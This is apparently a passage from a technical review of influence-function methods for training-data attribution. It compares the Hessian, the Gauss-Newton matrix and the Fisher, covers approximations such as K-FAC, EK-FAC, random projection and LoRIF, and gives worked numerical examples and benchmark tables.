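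### The residual term in ReLU networks

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. If we vary the weights of only one layer in a plain ReLU network, the output is therefore a piecewise linear function of those weights. Its second derivatives with respect to them are zero, except at the kinks, where they do not exist.

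Weights in different layers multiply each other, so second derivatives across layers are usually not zero. Hong and colleagues give the example u = w₂ReLU(w₁x). Differentiating twice with respect to either weight gives zero, but differentiating once with respect to each gives x whenever w₁x is positive. If we divide R into one block for each pair of layers, the within-layer blocks on the diagonal are zero and the rest generally are not.

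H and G can differ for ReLU networks even where H exists, although Martens concludes that they coincide there. His argument accounts for the curvature of the activation functions but not for the products of weights from different layers. The two-parameter network is a counterexample because, with positive weights and an input of 1, it is the same as Hong and colleagues' ReLU network. Its matrices H = [[1, −2], [−2, 1]] and G = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] agree only on the diagonal.

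K-FAC and similar methods keep only the within-layer blocks, which are the same for H and G in a plain ReLU network. These methods therefore lose nothing more by starting from G. In the two-parameter network, keeping only these blocks reduces both matrices to the identity. The identity is positive definite, but without damping it gives a predicted effect of −18, compared with a limit of −9 for the full G. Dropping cross-layer curvature can therefore change the prediction substantially even when it fixes the sign.

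Smooth activation functions such as tanh have curvature within each layer, so the zero blocks become nonzero. The same is true of attention layers in language models, where some weights act through a softmax.

### Is the residual term worth keeping?

Martens offers several reasons to prefer G when training a network, but describes them as speculation. One is that each optimizer step moves the parameters, so the optimizer benefits from curvature that remains reliable away from the starting point. The network's contribution to the curvature depends on the signs of many intermediate derivatives, which can change often as the parameters move, while the loss function's contribution stays positive everywhere.

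This reason is weaker for influence functions, whose formula describes an infinitesimal change at one point. The derivation uses the exact local curvature, and the one-parameter example above shows the error that results from using anything else. Hong and colleagues likewise caution that the preference for G in optimization does not make R irrelevant to influence functions. But removing an example is a finite change, so distance still matters somewhat.

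Martens's other main reason for using G applies better to influence functions. Every example's contribution to G is positive semidefinite, so there is no negative curvature to cancel the positive curvature from other examples. A random subset of the training data should therefore give a more reliable estimate of G than of H. Influence calculations on large datasets often estimate curvature from such subsets, so they gain the same advantage.

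### G depends on how we divide the loss

The derivation divides each example's loss into an inner function, the network, and an outer function, which compares the outputs with the target. Other divisions give different matrices. In an extreme case from Kunstner and colleagues, the inner function returns the parameters unchanged, and the outer function contains both the network and the squared error. The inner function is already linear, so G equals H. But the outer function is generally not convex, so G can have negative eigenvalues.

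According to Martens, Schraudolph recommended putting as much of the computation as possible into the outer function while keeping that function convex. G includes the outer function's curvature but not the inner function's. For a classifier, this means treating the softmax as part of the loss, so that the network's outputs are the softmax's inputs.

The choice of how to split the loss into inner and outer functions can change G a lot. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, so the other class has probability δ = 0.01. With the softmax in the outer function, the example contributes δ(1 − δ)JᵀJ = 0.0099 JᵀJ to G. If the inner function returns the probability instead, the outer function is −log, which is also convex, but the contribution is δ²JᵀJ = 0.0001 JᵀJ. This is 99 times smaller, though the network and loss are the same. The second split produces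 the empirical Fisher.

To exclude such cases, Kunstner and colleagues propose adding to the definition of G the condition that the gradient of the outer function can reach zero for each example, so that R can in principle vanish. The function −log fails this condition because its slope is never zero for a probability between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the condition also rules out softmax cross-entropy with a single correct class, since its output gradient approaches zero only as the outputs grow without bound.

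The outer function has to be convex, which limits how much of the computation it can include. Suppose we train the two-class classifier with the squared error ½(s − 1)², where s is the probability of the correct class. As a function of the network's output before the probability is computed, this loss has curvature s(1 − s)²(3s − 1), which is negative when s is below one third. At s = 0.1 it is about −0.057. If we instead put the computation of the probability in the inner function, the outer function is an ordinary squared error, and the same example contributes 0.0081 JᵀJ, which is positive semidefinite.

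When the outer function is nonconvex, the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix is still a usable approximation to H, as Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) note in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*. It is still exact when the inner function is linear. But it may have negative eigenvalues, so a small amount of damping no longer guarantees that it is invertible, and the problems with inverting H can return.

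### Two divisions of the loss for diffusion models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to choose a division for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. During training, the network receives an image with random noise added and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise, averaged over noise levels and random draws.

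One way to split a diffusion model's loss is to treat the noise prediction as the inner function and the squared error as the outer function. The output Hessian is then twice the identity, and G is an average of 2JᵀJ. Another way is to use exp(−ℓ) as the inner function and −log as the outer function, where ℓ is an image's whole averaged loss. G is then the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ, the empirical Fisher, which earlier attribution methods for diffusion models used.

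Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer to divide the loss at the noise prediction because the resulting G equals the Hessian whenever the network is linear in its parameters. The other matrix equals the Hessian only if exp(−ℓ) is linear, which it isn't even for a linear network with squared error. Dividing at the noise prediction also makes G independent of the actual noise, so replacing the noise targets with zeros would leave it unchanged. One earlier method had made that replacement to improve its scores, which changed its curvature matrix as well as its gradients.

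They compared the two options on a model trained on 5,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. Both matrices were too large to use directly, so they approximated each one with K-FAC, which represents each layer's block by two smaller matrices, and with EK-FAC, which also corrects the eigenvalues. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image. The "expand" version of K-FAC handles these positions separately, while the "reduce" version adds them up first. The table gives LDS values for predicting the loss on generated images, using the best damping value for each method.

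| Approximation | Divided at the noise prediction | Divided at exp(−ℓ) |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, expand | 0.267 | 0.252 |
| K-FAC, expand | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| EK-FAC, reduce | 0.188 | – |
| K-FAC, reduce | 0.075 | 0.062 |

Dividing at the noise prediction scored higher in all three matched comparisons, but only by 0.013 to 0.030, and each score has a standard error of 0.007 to 0.009. The choice between "expand" and "reduce" made a much larger difference. For comparison, retraining one model on each subset of the data scored 0.503.

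The small gap probably understates the difference between the original matrices. To apply the "expand" version to the second matrix, Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to move the averages over noise levels and random draws outside the product ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ. After that change, the two approximations differ only in whether the noise targets are the actual noise from training or samples from the model's own predictive distribution.

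The gap was wider against *TRAK*, which scored 0.103 on the same task. But *TRAK* uses the second matrix and compresses the gradients with random projections instead of K-FAC, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the loss differently. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that better approximations to the Hessian lead to better attribution, but they did not measure how close any of these matrices was to H.

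## When is the Gauss-Newton matrix the Fisher information matrix?

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Its definition uses only first derivatives, not the Hessian. For squared error and softmax cross-entropy, F still equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G, so papers on influence functions often use the two names interchangeably. The two matrices differ for some other losses.

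### Defining the Fisher

Suppose the network's outputs determine a probability distribution p(y | x, θ) over the possible labels y of an input x, and the loss on a training example is −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ). Cross-entropy has this form. So does the squared error ½(u − y)², apart from a constant, if the model's distribution is a Gaussian with mean u and variance 1. The Fisher is

F = (1/N) Σᵢ E[∇log p(ŷ | xᵢ, θ) ∇log p(ŷ | xᵢ, θ)ᵀ], with ŷ drawn from p(· | xᵢ, θ).

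To compute the Fisher, we take each training input and compute the gradient for every label the model could predict. We then take the outer product of each gradient with itself and weight it by the probability the model gives that label. This calculation doesn't use the actual training labels, unlike the empirical Fisher, which uses only those.

F never has negative eigenvalues, because vᵀFv is an average of the squares (vᵀ∇log p)². Martens shows that for a small step v, ½vᵀFv approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the step. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so F has large eigenvalues in directions that change the predictions quickly.

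### The Fisher as an expected Hessian

Differentiating log p twice gives

−∇²log p = ∇log p ∇log pᵀ − (1/p)∇²p.

Now average both sides over labels drawn from the model. Each label's weight is p, which cancels the 1/p in the last term and leaves the sum of ∇²p over all labels. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the second derivatives of their sum are zero and the last term vanishes. (For continuous labels, an integral replaces the sum, and we need to be able to exchange it with the derivatives.) Therefore

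F = (1/N) Σᵢ E[−∇²log p(ŷ | xᵢ, θ)].

The matrix −∇²log p is the Hessian of one example's loss. As Martens points out, F and H are both averages of this matrix, but H uses the labels in the training set and F uses labels from the model.

For the two-parameter network u = ab at a = b = 1, the Hessian for a label y is [[1, 2 − y], [2 − y, 1]]. The actual label is 4, so the off-diagonal entries are −2, which produces the negative eigenvalue. The model's own distribution has mean 1, so averaging the Hessian over it replaces y with 1 and gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which is G. The definition in terms of gradients gives the same matrix, because the gradient is (1 − y)(1, 1) and (1 − y)² averages to the variance, which is 1.

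The residual term R disappears in this average because it multiplies the network's second derivatives by the output gradient, which averages to zero when the labels come from the model. R is therefore nonzero only because the actual labels differ from what the model predicts on average.

### Why F equals G for common losses

The gradient of an example's loss is Jᵢᵀdᵢ, where Jᵢ is the output Jacobian and dᵢ the output gradient. The Jacobian does not depend on the label, so we can take it outside the expectation:

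F = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ E[dᵢdᵢᵀ] Jᵢ = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ E[H_y] Jᵢ

The second step applies the previous result to the outputs instead of the parameters. G has the same form as F, but uses H_y at the actual label instead of the average of H_y over labels drawn from the model. If H_y does not depend on the label, this average equals H_y at the actual label, so F = G.

This condition holds whenever the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family, which is a set of distributions of the form

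log p(y | u) = uᵀT(y) − A(u) + log h(y).

Here T and h depend only on the label, and A(u) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The label and the outputs appear together only in uᵀT(y), which is linear in u, so its second derivatives with respect to u are zero. The output Hessian is therefore ∇²A(u) for every label.

For a softmax classifier, T(y) is the one-hot label vector and A(u) is log Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), whose Hessian is diag(π) − ππᵀ. For a Gaussian with variance 1, A(u) is ½‖u‖², whose Hessian is the identity. These are the two output Hessians from the previous section.

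In binary classification we can check the result by hand. Let p be the predicted probability of class 1 and t the label, 0 or 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the single output is p − t. The model draws t = 1 with probability p and t = 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average of (p − t)² is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

which is also the second derivative of the loss. With p = 0.9, the likely label contributes 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the unlikely one contributes 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. Together they make 0.09, so nine tenths of the curvature comes from a label that the model considers improbable.

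Whether G equals F also depends on the scale of the loss. If we train with ½(u − y)² but assume that the labels have variance σ², F equals G/σ². With σ² = 0.01, F is a hundred times larger than G. Without damping, this factor would rescale every influence score equally, but with a fixed damping strength λ, it also changes how strongly damping affects each direction.

Penalties on the parameters have to be handled separately because they do not depend on the network's predictions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) derives the Hessian of logistic regression with the penalty (β/2)‖θ‖². This Hessian is βI plus the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ, and that average is both F and G. A researcher who replaces H with F therefore has to add βI to F.

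### When the two matrices differ

Some regression networks predict the variance of the label as well as its mean. Martens considers a network with two outputs, the mean μ and the logarithm of the variance, γ. Apart from a constant, the loss is ½γ + (y − μ)²/(2e^γ). Writing r for y − μ, the output Hessian is

H_y = e^(−γ) [[1, r], [r, r²/2]].

This matrix depends on the label through r. Its determinant is −e^(−2γ)r²/2, so it has a negative eigenvalue unless the predicted mean equals the label. With μ = γ = 0 and y = 2, for example, the eigenvalues are about 3.56 and −0.56. The loss is therefore not convex in the outputs, and G can have negative eigenvalues.

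When y comes from the model, r averages to zero and r² averages to e^γ. The matrix at the centre of the Fisher is therefore

E[H_y] = [[e^(−γ), 0], [0, ½]],

which is positive definite for every γ. Martens suggests using this matrix in place of H_y. Alternatively, one can add a final step to the network that converts μ and γ into the natural parameters μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), and then compute G as usual. Both methods give F.

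However, F can differ from H even when the network's outputs are linear in the parameters. Suppose a model always predicts a mean of zero and has one parameter, with γ = θx. Its loss is convex in γ, so G has no negative eigenvalues. If the training points (x, y²) are (1, 2) and (2, 0.5), the loss is minimized at θ = 0. There, G and H both equal the average of x²y²/2, which is 1, while F is the average of x²/2, which is 1.25. Giving the first point more weight raises θ at a rate of 0.5. The estimate based on G is also 0.5, but the one based on F is 0.4.

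| Property | G | F |
|---|---|---|
| Has no negative eigenvalues | If the loss is convex in the outputs | Always |
| Equals H when the outputs are linear in the parameters | Always | If H_y does not depend on the label |
| Stays the same if we relabel the data at fixed parameters | If H_y does not depend on the label | Always |
| Depends on how we divide the computation between network and loss | Yes | No |
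| Requires a probability distribution over labels | No | Yes |

The fourth row follows from the definition of F, which uses derivatives of log p with respect to the parameters and does not involve an intermediate output. The earlier two-class prediction contributed either 0.0099 JᵀJ or 0.0001 JᵀJ to G, depending on the division, but it contributes 0.0099 JᵀJ to F in both cases.

The last row restricts F to losses that correspond to a distribution. Martens explains that one can often construct the distribution by making the probability of y proportional to exp(−loss). This works if the sum or integral of exp(−loss) over all labels is finite and the same for every output, because otherwise normalizing would change the loss by an amount that depends on the output. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yu)² with labels of 1 and −1, does not meet this condition, since the sum is about 0.74 at u =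 0 and 1.02 at u = 1. G still exists because the loss is convex in u.

### Estimating the Fisher with sampled labels

One can estimate F by running the network on each training input, drawing one label from its predicted distribution, backpropagating the loss as if that label were correct, and averaging the outer products of the resulting gradients. This estimate is unbiased. Grosse and colleagues call the sampled gradients "pseudo-gradients" to distinguish them from training gradients. The sampled labels affect only the curvature matrix, and the vector g in the influence formula is still the gradient for the actual label.

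A single sample can be far from the average. In the binary example with p = 0.9, the squared output gradient is 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.81 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 0.09 and its standard deviation is 0.24. At p = 0.99, the standard deviation is almost ten times the mean, so a confident model needs more samples for the same relative accuracy. Averaging over many inputs reduces this noise. With 10,000 inputs that all had p = 0.9 and the same Jacobian, the standard error would be 2.7% of the mean.

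Influence estimates use the inverse (F + λI)⁻¹, and an unbiased estimate of F does not give an unbiased estimate of this inverse. For a single input with p = 0.9, a Jacobian of 1 and λ = 0.01, the correct inverse is 1/0.10 = 10. Estimating F from one sampled label gives an inverse of 1/0.02 = 50 with probability 0.9 and 1/0.82 ≈ 1.2 with probability 0.1, for an average of about 45. The bias shrinks with more data, but it is largest in directions where few inputs contribute to the curvature.

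Sampling also limits the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Each sampled label adds one outer product, so sampling one label for each of the N inputs gives at most N nonzero eigenvalues. F can have up to NK when the network has K outputs. In directions orthogonal to every sampled gradient, the damped inverse multiplies by 1/λ. Drawing new labels on further passes through the data covers more of these directions.

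According to Kunstner and colleagues, the one-sample estimate takes as much computation as the empirical Fisher, since both need one gradient per example. They advise against averaging many samples per input, because each new label requires another computationally intensive backward pass through the same network. Computing the Jacobian once and using JᵀH_yJ avoids repeating that pass for each sampled label and removes the sampling noise. But the Jacobian contains the gradient of every output, so computing it is manageable for ten classes and takes a great deal of computation for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

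Kunstner and colleagues also note that some software always uses the model's most likely label. This shortcut removes the randomness but gives the wrong matrix. In the binary example it always returns 0.01 instead of 0.09, because it never uses the unlikely label that accounts for most of the curvature. Under squared error, the most likely label is the prediction itself, so every gradient and the resulting estimate are zero.

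### Sampling for next-token prediction

A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, so each input is the training text before a position, and the label is the next token. To estimate F, we leave the training text unchanged and sample a token at every position from the model's predicted distribution there. We use the sampled tokens only as labels in the loss, not as context for later positions.

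If the model instead generated whole texts, the contexts would also come from the model, and the resulting matrix would be the Fisher for the distribution over complete texts. This matrix generally differs from G on the training data.

One backward pass is enough for a whole sequence when the target tokens are sampled from the model. With the context fixed, the gradients at different positions are independent and average to zero, so products of gradients from two different positions also average to zero. The outer product of the summed gradient therefore has the same expected value as the sum of the outer products at each position. This doesn't work with the actual tokens, because their gradients may not average to zero.

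Many training programs average the loss over the tokens of a sequence instead of summing it. For a sequence of T tokens, averaging divides G by T but divides the outer product of the gradient by T², so we have to multiply the outer product by T to recover G for the averaged loss. Otherwise, the estimated curvature for a sequence of 1,000 tokens would be a thousand times too small, and an ordinary amount of damping could overwhelm it.

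### Conflicting names

Statisticians and machine learning researchers use the same names for different matrices. Kunstner and colleagues set out the conflict as follows.

| Inputs | Labels | Name in statistics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the true input distribution | Drawn from the model | Fisher | – |
| Training inputs | Drawn from the model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher |
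| Training inputs | Actual training labels | – | Empirical Fisher |

In statistics, "empirical" means that observed inputs replace the input distribution, which is usually unknown. In machine learning, it means that both the inputs and the labels come from the data. Kunstner and colleagues consider the statistical usage more accurate but adopt the machine learning usage because more of their readers know it.

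Some papers call the matrix computed with the actual labels "the Fisher", and Martens notes that others call it the Gauss-Newton matrix. Names in software are also unreliable. K-FAC originally used labels sampled from the model, but Kunstner and colleagues report that other programmers have reimplemented it with the actual labels. The only safe way to identify the matrix is to check whether its labels come from the data or are sampled from the model.

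### How the Fisher entered influence estimation

Statisticians had long used the Fisher in place of the Hessian when fitting models. This method, Fisher scoring, replaces the observed second derivatives of the log-likelihood in Newton's method with their expected values. In logistic regression the observed and expected derivatives are equal, so Fisher scoring and Newton's method take identical steps. Kunstner and colleagues trace the link between the Fisher and the Gauss-Newton matrix back to this work. For neural networks, they credit Heskes with showing in 2000 that the two matrices are equal for squared error, Pascanu and Bengio with showing the same for cross-entropy in 2014, and Martens with extending the result to exponential families.

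*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) was an early use of an information matrix, 𝓘, to trace predictions back to training data. It represents each data point by the gradient fᵢ of its log-likelihood and measures the similarity of two points by the Fisher kernel, fᵢᵀ𝓘⁻¹fⱼ. If one point is a training example and the other is a query, the kernel is the training example's influence on the query's loss with 𝓘 in place of H and the sign reversed, so a positive value marks a helpful example. Khanna and colleagues use the kernel to choose a small set of training examples that together represent a group of test predictions. Other users of Fisher kernels often replace 𝓘 with the identity, but Khanna and colleagues kept the full matrix because replacing it made a significant difference to their method's performance.

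They call 𝓘 the Fisher information matrix, but they define it as an average over p(X), which they later describe as the data distribution and in practice replace with the dataset. If p(X) is the data distribution, 𝓘 uses the actual labels and is the empirical Fisher. Their results are therefore evidence that some rescaling of the gradients helps, but not that the model-sampled Fisher is the right choice.

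Later papers on influence functions start from the Gauss-Newton matrix G and use the Fisher matrix F to compute it. Grosse and colleagues cite Teso and colleagues (2021) and Bae and colleagues (2022) for earlier uses of the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. In their study of language models, they use EK-FAC, the version of K-FAC with corrected eigenvalues. Martens and Grosse designed K-FAC to approximate F, but Grosse and colleagues describe it as an approximation to G because the two matrices are equal for softmax outputs. Heo and colleagues rely on the same equality in their work on the joint influence of groups of examples. They state that it holds for all the losses they use (softmax cross-entropy, squared error and the token-level loss of language models) and that it justifies applying methods built for F to G.

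## What does the substitution make cheaper to compute?

Replacing the Hessian H with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix G saves compute mainly because G can be stored in a compressed form that is easy to invert. This works because each training example contributes a low-rank matrix to G, built entirely from first derivatives. The substitution does little to reduce the work in each step of an iterative solver, which multiplies the curvature matrix by a vector. With either matrix, that product takes a small multiple of the compute for one gradient.

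### Multiplying by a vector

Automatic differentiation computes Hv by differentiating the gradient in the direction v. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), this takes a constant multiple of the time needed to evaluate the function itself, and products with G are similarly efficient. *A Distributed Optimisation Framework Combining Natural Gradient with Hessian-Free* (2021) breaks the product Gv into three steps:

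1. Compute Jv, the rate at which the outputs change as the parameters move along v. One modified forward pass does this.
2. Multiply the result by the output Hessian H_y.
3. Backpropagate H_yJv as if it were the output gradient, which gives JᵀH_yJv.

In the two-parameter network u = ab at a = b = 1, moving the parameters along v = (1, 0) changes the output at a rate of 1. Multiplying this rate by H_y = 1 leaves it at 1, and backpropagating it gives Gv = (1, 1), the first column of G.

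The second step takes almost no time, even with many outputs. For softmax cross-entropy, *Small steps and giant leaps* (2018) multiplies a vector z by H_y without forming the matrix. It multiplies each entry of z by its class probability, then subtracts π(πᵀz), where π is the vector of class probabilities. With probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and z = (1, 0, 0), the result is (0.21, −0.14, −0.07), the first column of the H_y calculated earlier. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, H_y would have 2.5 billion entries at every position, but this method needs only vectors of length 50,000.

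*On the Promise of the Stochastic Generalized Gauss-Newton Method for Training DNNs* (2020) shows that multiplying a vector by the network's Jacobian takes at most as much computation as two forward evaluations of the network, and multiplying by the Jacobian's transpose at most as much as three. Multiplying a vector by G therefore takes at most about five forward evaluations. Applying the same bounds to the derivative of a gradient gives about six for H, so the difference is small.

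### Inverting a smaller matrix

For N examples with K outputs each, G has at most NK nonzero eigenvalues, so we can replace the D-by-D inversion with an NK-by-NK one. This helps when NK is much smaller than D.

For a loss that is convex in the outputs, we can write each example's output Hessian as BᵢBᵢᵀ. Placing the matrices JᵢᵀBᵢ/√N side by side gives a D-by-NK matrix V with G = VVᵀ. The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting a matrix of this form plus a multiple of the identity, then gives

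(G + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − V(VᵀV + λI)⁻¹Vᵀ].

The only inverse on the right is of an NK-by-NK matrix. In the two-parameter network, V is the single column (1, 1), so VᵀV = 2. With λ = 0.1 and g = −3(1, 1), we have gᵀg = 18 and Vᵀg = −6, so

gᵀ(G + 0.1I)⁻¹g = (18 − 36/2.1)/0.1 ≈ 8.57.

This matches the earlier result from the full matrix, apart from the minus sign in the influence formula.

Now take 1,000 training examples, 10 outputs and 100 million parameters, with four bytes per number.

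| Matrix | Dimensions | Entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10⁸ by 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 40 petabytes |
| VᵀV | 10⁴ by 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
| V (the stacked, weighted Jacobians) | 10⁸ by 10⁴ | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |

The small matrix fits on an ordinary GPU, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹² operations instead of 10²⁴. Forming VᵀV takes most of the computation, on the order of 10¹⁶ operations. We can do this for two groups of examples at a time, without holding all of V in memory. Afterwards, multiplying by Vᵀ takes one forward-derivative pass over the training set, and multiplying by V takes one backward pass.

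The small matrix VᵀV also gives the eigenvectors of G. *ViViT* (2021) shows that if e is a unit eigenvector of VᵀV with a nonzero eigenvalue h, then Ve/√h is a unit eigenvector of G with the same eigenvalue. A researcher can therefore examine the curvature of a large network without forming G.

The advantage disappears as the dataset grows. With 50,000 examples and 10 outputs, VᵀV takes up a terabyte. For a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, a single sequence of 1,000 tokens can contribute up to 50 million columns to V. Using one gradient per example, with sampled labels, reduces the number of columns to N but gives only an estimate of G.

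### Factoring each layer

K-FAC uses a different property of G and does not require a small dataset. For a linear layer with M inputs and P outputs, let a be the vector of input activations and b the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, which backpropagation computes. The gradient with respect to the weights is then the outer product baᵀ.

Every entry of this gradient is an entry of b times an entry of a. If we multiply two entries together, we get

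(bᵢaⱼ)(bₖaₗ) = (aⱼaₗ)(bᵢbₖ).

The layer's gradient, written as a vector, is a ⊗ b, where a contains only activations and b only backpropagated signals. The outer product of this gradient with itself is therefore the Kronecker product aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ, formed by replacing each entry of aaᵀ with that entry times bbᵀ. When G equals the Fisher, the layer's block of G is the average of these products over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's predictions.

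An average of Kronecker products is not generally a Kronecker product itself. K-FAC approximates it by averaging the two factors separately:

average of (aaᵀ ⊗ bbᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S the average of bbᵀ.

The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. To apply it to a vector, we arrange the vector as a P-by-M matrix X and compute S⁻¹XA⁻¹. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its block of G has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 terabytes, while A and S together take up 8 megabytes. Inverting the block directly would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, compared with about 2 × 10⁹ for inverting A and S.

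K-FAC assumes that gradients in different layers are uncorrelated and that a layer's activations are independent of its backpropagated signals. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC's matrix A ⊗ S but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared component of the sampled gradients along that eigenvector. Suppose a layer has one weight, with activation a and backpropagated signal b. If a² = 1 and b² = 4 on one example, and a² = 4 and b² = 1 on another, the average of a²b² is 4. EK-FAC gives this value, while K-FAC multiplies the separate averages and gets 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. In larger layers, EK-FAC's eigenvectors may still be wrong.

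The eigenvectors also make damping easy, because we only have to add λ to each eigenvalue. We can't generally invert A ⊗ S + λI by inverting two factors, since it is not generally a Kronecker product. For a network with a fixed number of equally wide layers, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* gives the time for EK-FAC's eigendecompositions as order D^(3/2) and the storage as order D. A full eigendecomposition would take order D³ time and order D² storage.

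Language models complicate this because a layer processes many tokens, and its gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. Grosse and colleagues estimate A and S as if the tokens were independent, then fit the eigenvalues to the summed gradients. For each layer, EK-FAC stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight, which is 5.25 for a layer that expands 768 inputs to 3,072 outputs. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues divided each layer's matrix into smaller blocks to save memory.

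Influence estimation needs this setup only once per model and can reuse the same factors for every query. The setup's computational demands would matter during training, when the curvature changes with every step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* also uses the factors to speed up an iterative solver. Multiplying each update by the inverse of the EK-FAC matrix makes progress more even across directions of high and low curvature. Starting from zero, the first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC estimate. Hundreds of further steps correct it, whereas the plain solver may need thousands.

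Even when computing the inverse takes little compute, the training gradients still have to be computed. Grosse and colleagues note that searching a whole pretraining corpus for a single query would take as much compute as pretraining. They keep compressed query gradients in memory so that they can use each training gradient for many queries, but a later batch of queries requires another pass through the data.

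### Projecting the gradients first

Another option is to compute each training gradient once and save a compressed version. Let Φ be a random matrix with far fewer rows than D. For any gradient g,

Φ(ggᵀ)Φᵀ = (Φg)(Φg)ᵀ.

Projecting the outer product therefore gives the same matrix as projecting the gradient and then taking its outer product. We can average the outer products of the short projected gradients Φg to get the projected curvature matrix without forming the original. With 10,000 projected dimensions, the matrix takes up 400 megabytes regardless of model size. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate curvature in the projected space for this reason, and Heo and colleagues combine low-rank projection with EK-FAC.

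Inverting the projected curvature matrix does not give the projection of its inverse. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) shows that a random projection can distort influence scores even if it approximately preserves distances between gradients, the property researchers often cite to justify the method. Without damping, the projection preserves all influence scores between gradients in the range of the curvature matrix only if it has at least as many dimensions as the matrix's rank. For a model with more parameters than examples, that rank is typically about N, the number of examples.

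Damping can reduce the number of projected dimensions needed. Hu and colleagues replace the rank with the effective dimension, which is the sum of h/(h + λ) over the eigenvalues h, where λ is the damping term. The number of projected dimensions must then grow in proportion to the effective dimension divided by the square of the error tolerance. For example, a matrix with one eigenvalue of 10 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.001 has a rank of 1,000, but with λ = 0.1 its effective dimension is about 11.

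This guarantee can be loose because it measures error relative to the undamped scores. A unit gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.001 has an undamped score of 1,000 with itself and a damped score of about 9.9, so a tolerance of 0.1 would allow an error of 100. A query gradient can add another error if it has a component outside the range of the matrix, because that component has no effect on the exact score but can affect the projected one.

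### LoRIF

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) applied projection to models with up to 70 billion parameters. They built the curvature matrix from the gradients for the actual labels, although they call it a Gauss-Newton approximation.

Projecting the two sides of each layer's gradient separately, as the LoGRA method does, takes much less memory than projecting the whole gradient with one random matrix. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, dividing both dimensions by 8 reduces the gradient to a 384-by-96 matrix, or 36,864 numbers. A single random matrix for the same reduction would take up about 350 gigabytes, while the two smaller ones take up 5 megabytes.

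More projected dimensions give better attributions but require more storage. Dividing the same layer's dimensions by only 4 leaves 147,456 numbers per example, and the curvature matrix grows to 87 gigabytes. LoRIF reduces the storage for both the projected gradients and the curvature matrix. It approximates each projected gradient by the product of two thin matrices, which in the smallest version takes 960 numbers instead of 147,456. It also keeps the r largest singular values of the matrix of all training gradients and applies the Woodbury identity, so the inverse requires storing only r vectors. With r = 4,096, these vectors take about 2.4 gigabytes for this layer.

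Li and colleagues tested three models: GPT2-small, with 124 million parameters and 233,000 training sequences; OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples; and Apertus-70B, with 3.8 million. They used two H200 GPUs for Apertus-70B and one for the other models. The last column of the table gives the time to score 487 queries for GPT2-small and 1,000 for the others.

| Model | Method | Preprocessing | Storage | Time per batch of queries |
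|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | EK-FAC | 7 hours | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| GPT2-small | LoGRA | 19 minutes | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| GPT2-small | LoRIF | 48 minutes | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 470 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 seconds |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds |

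EK-FAC is slow here because it recomputes the training gradients for each batch, but its LDS was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for both projection methods at these settings. LoRIF's preprocessing takes longer than LoGRA's, so it saves time overall only if researchers reuse the stored gradients for more than about 46 batches of 1,000 queries on OLMo-3-7B, or about 295 on Apertus-70B.

Computing gradients accounts for nearly all the preprocessing on the two larger models, and compressing the curvature matrix does not reduce that work. Li and colleagues limited the gradient work by truncating each example to 1,024 tokens for OLMo-3-7B and 512 for Apertus-70B. They used only fine-tuning data for these two models, so the method has not been tested on a full pretraining corpus.

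### Why the Hessian lacks these shortcuts

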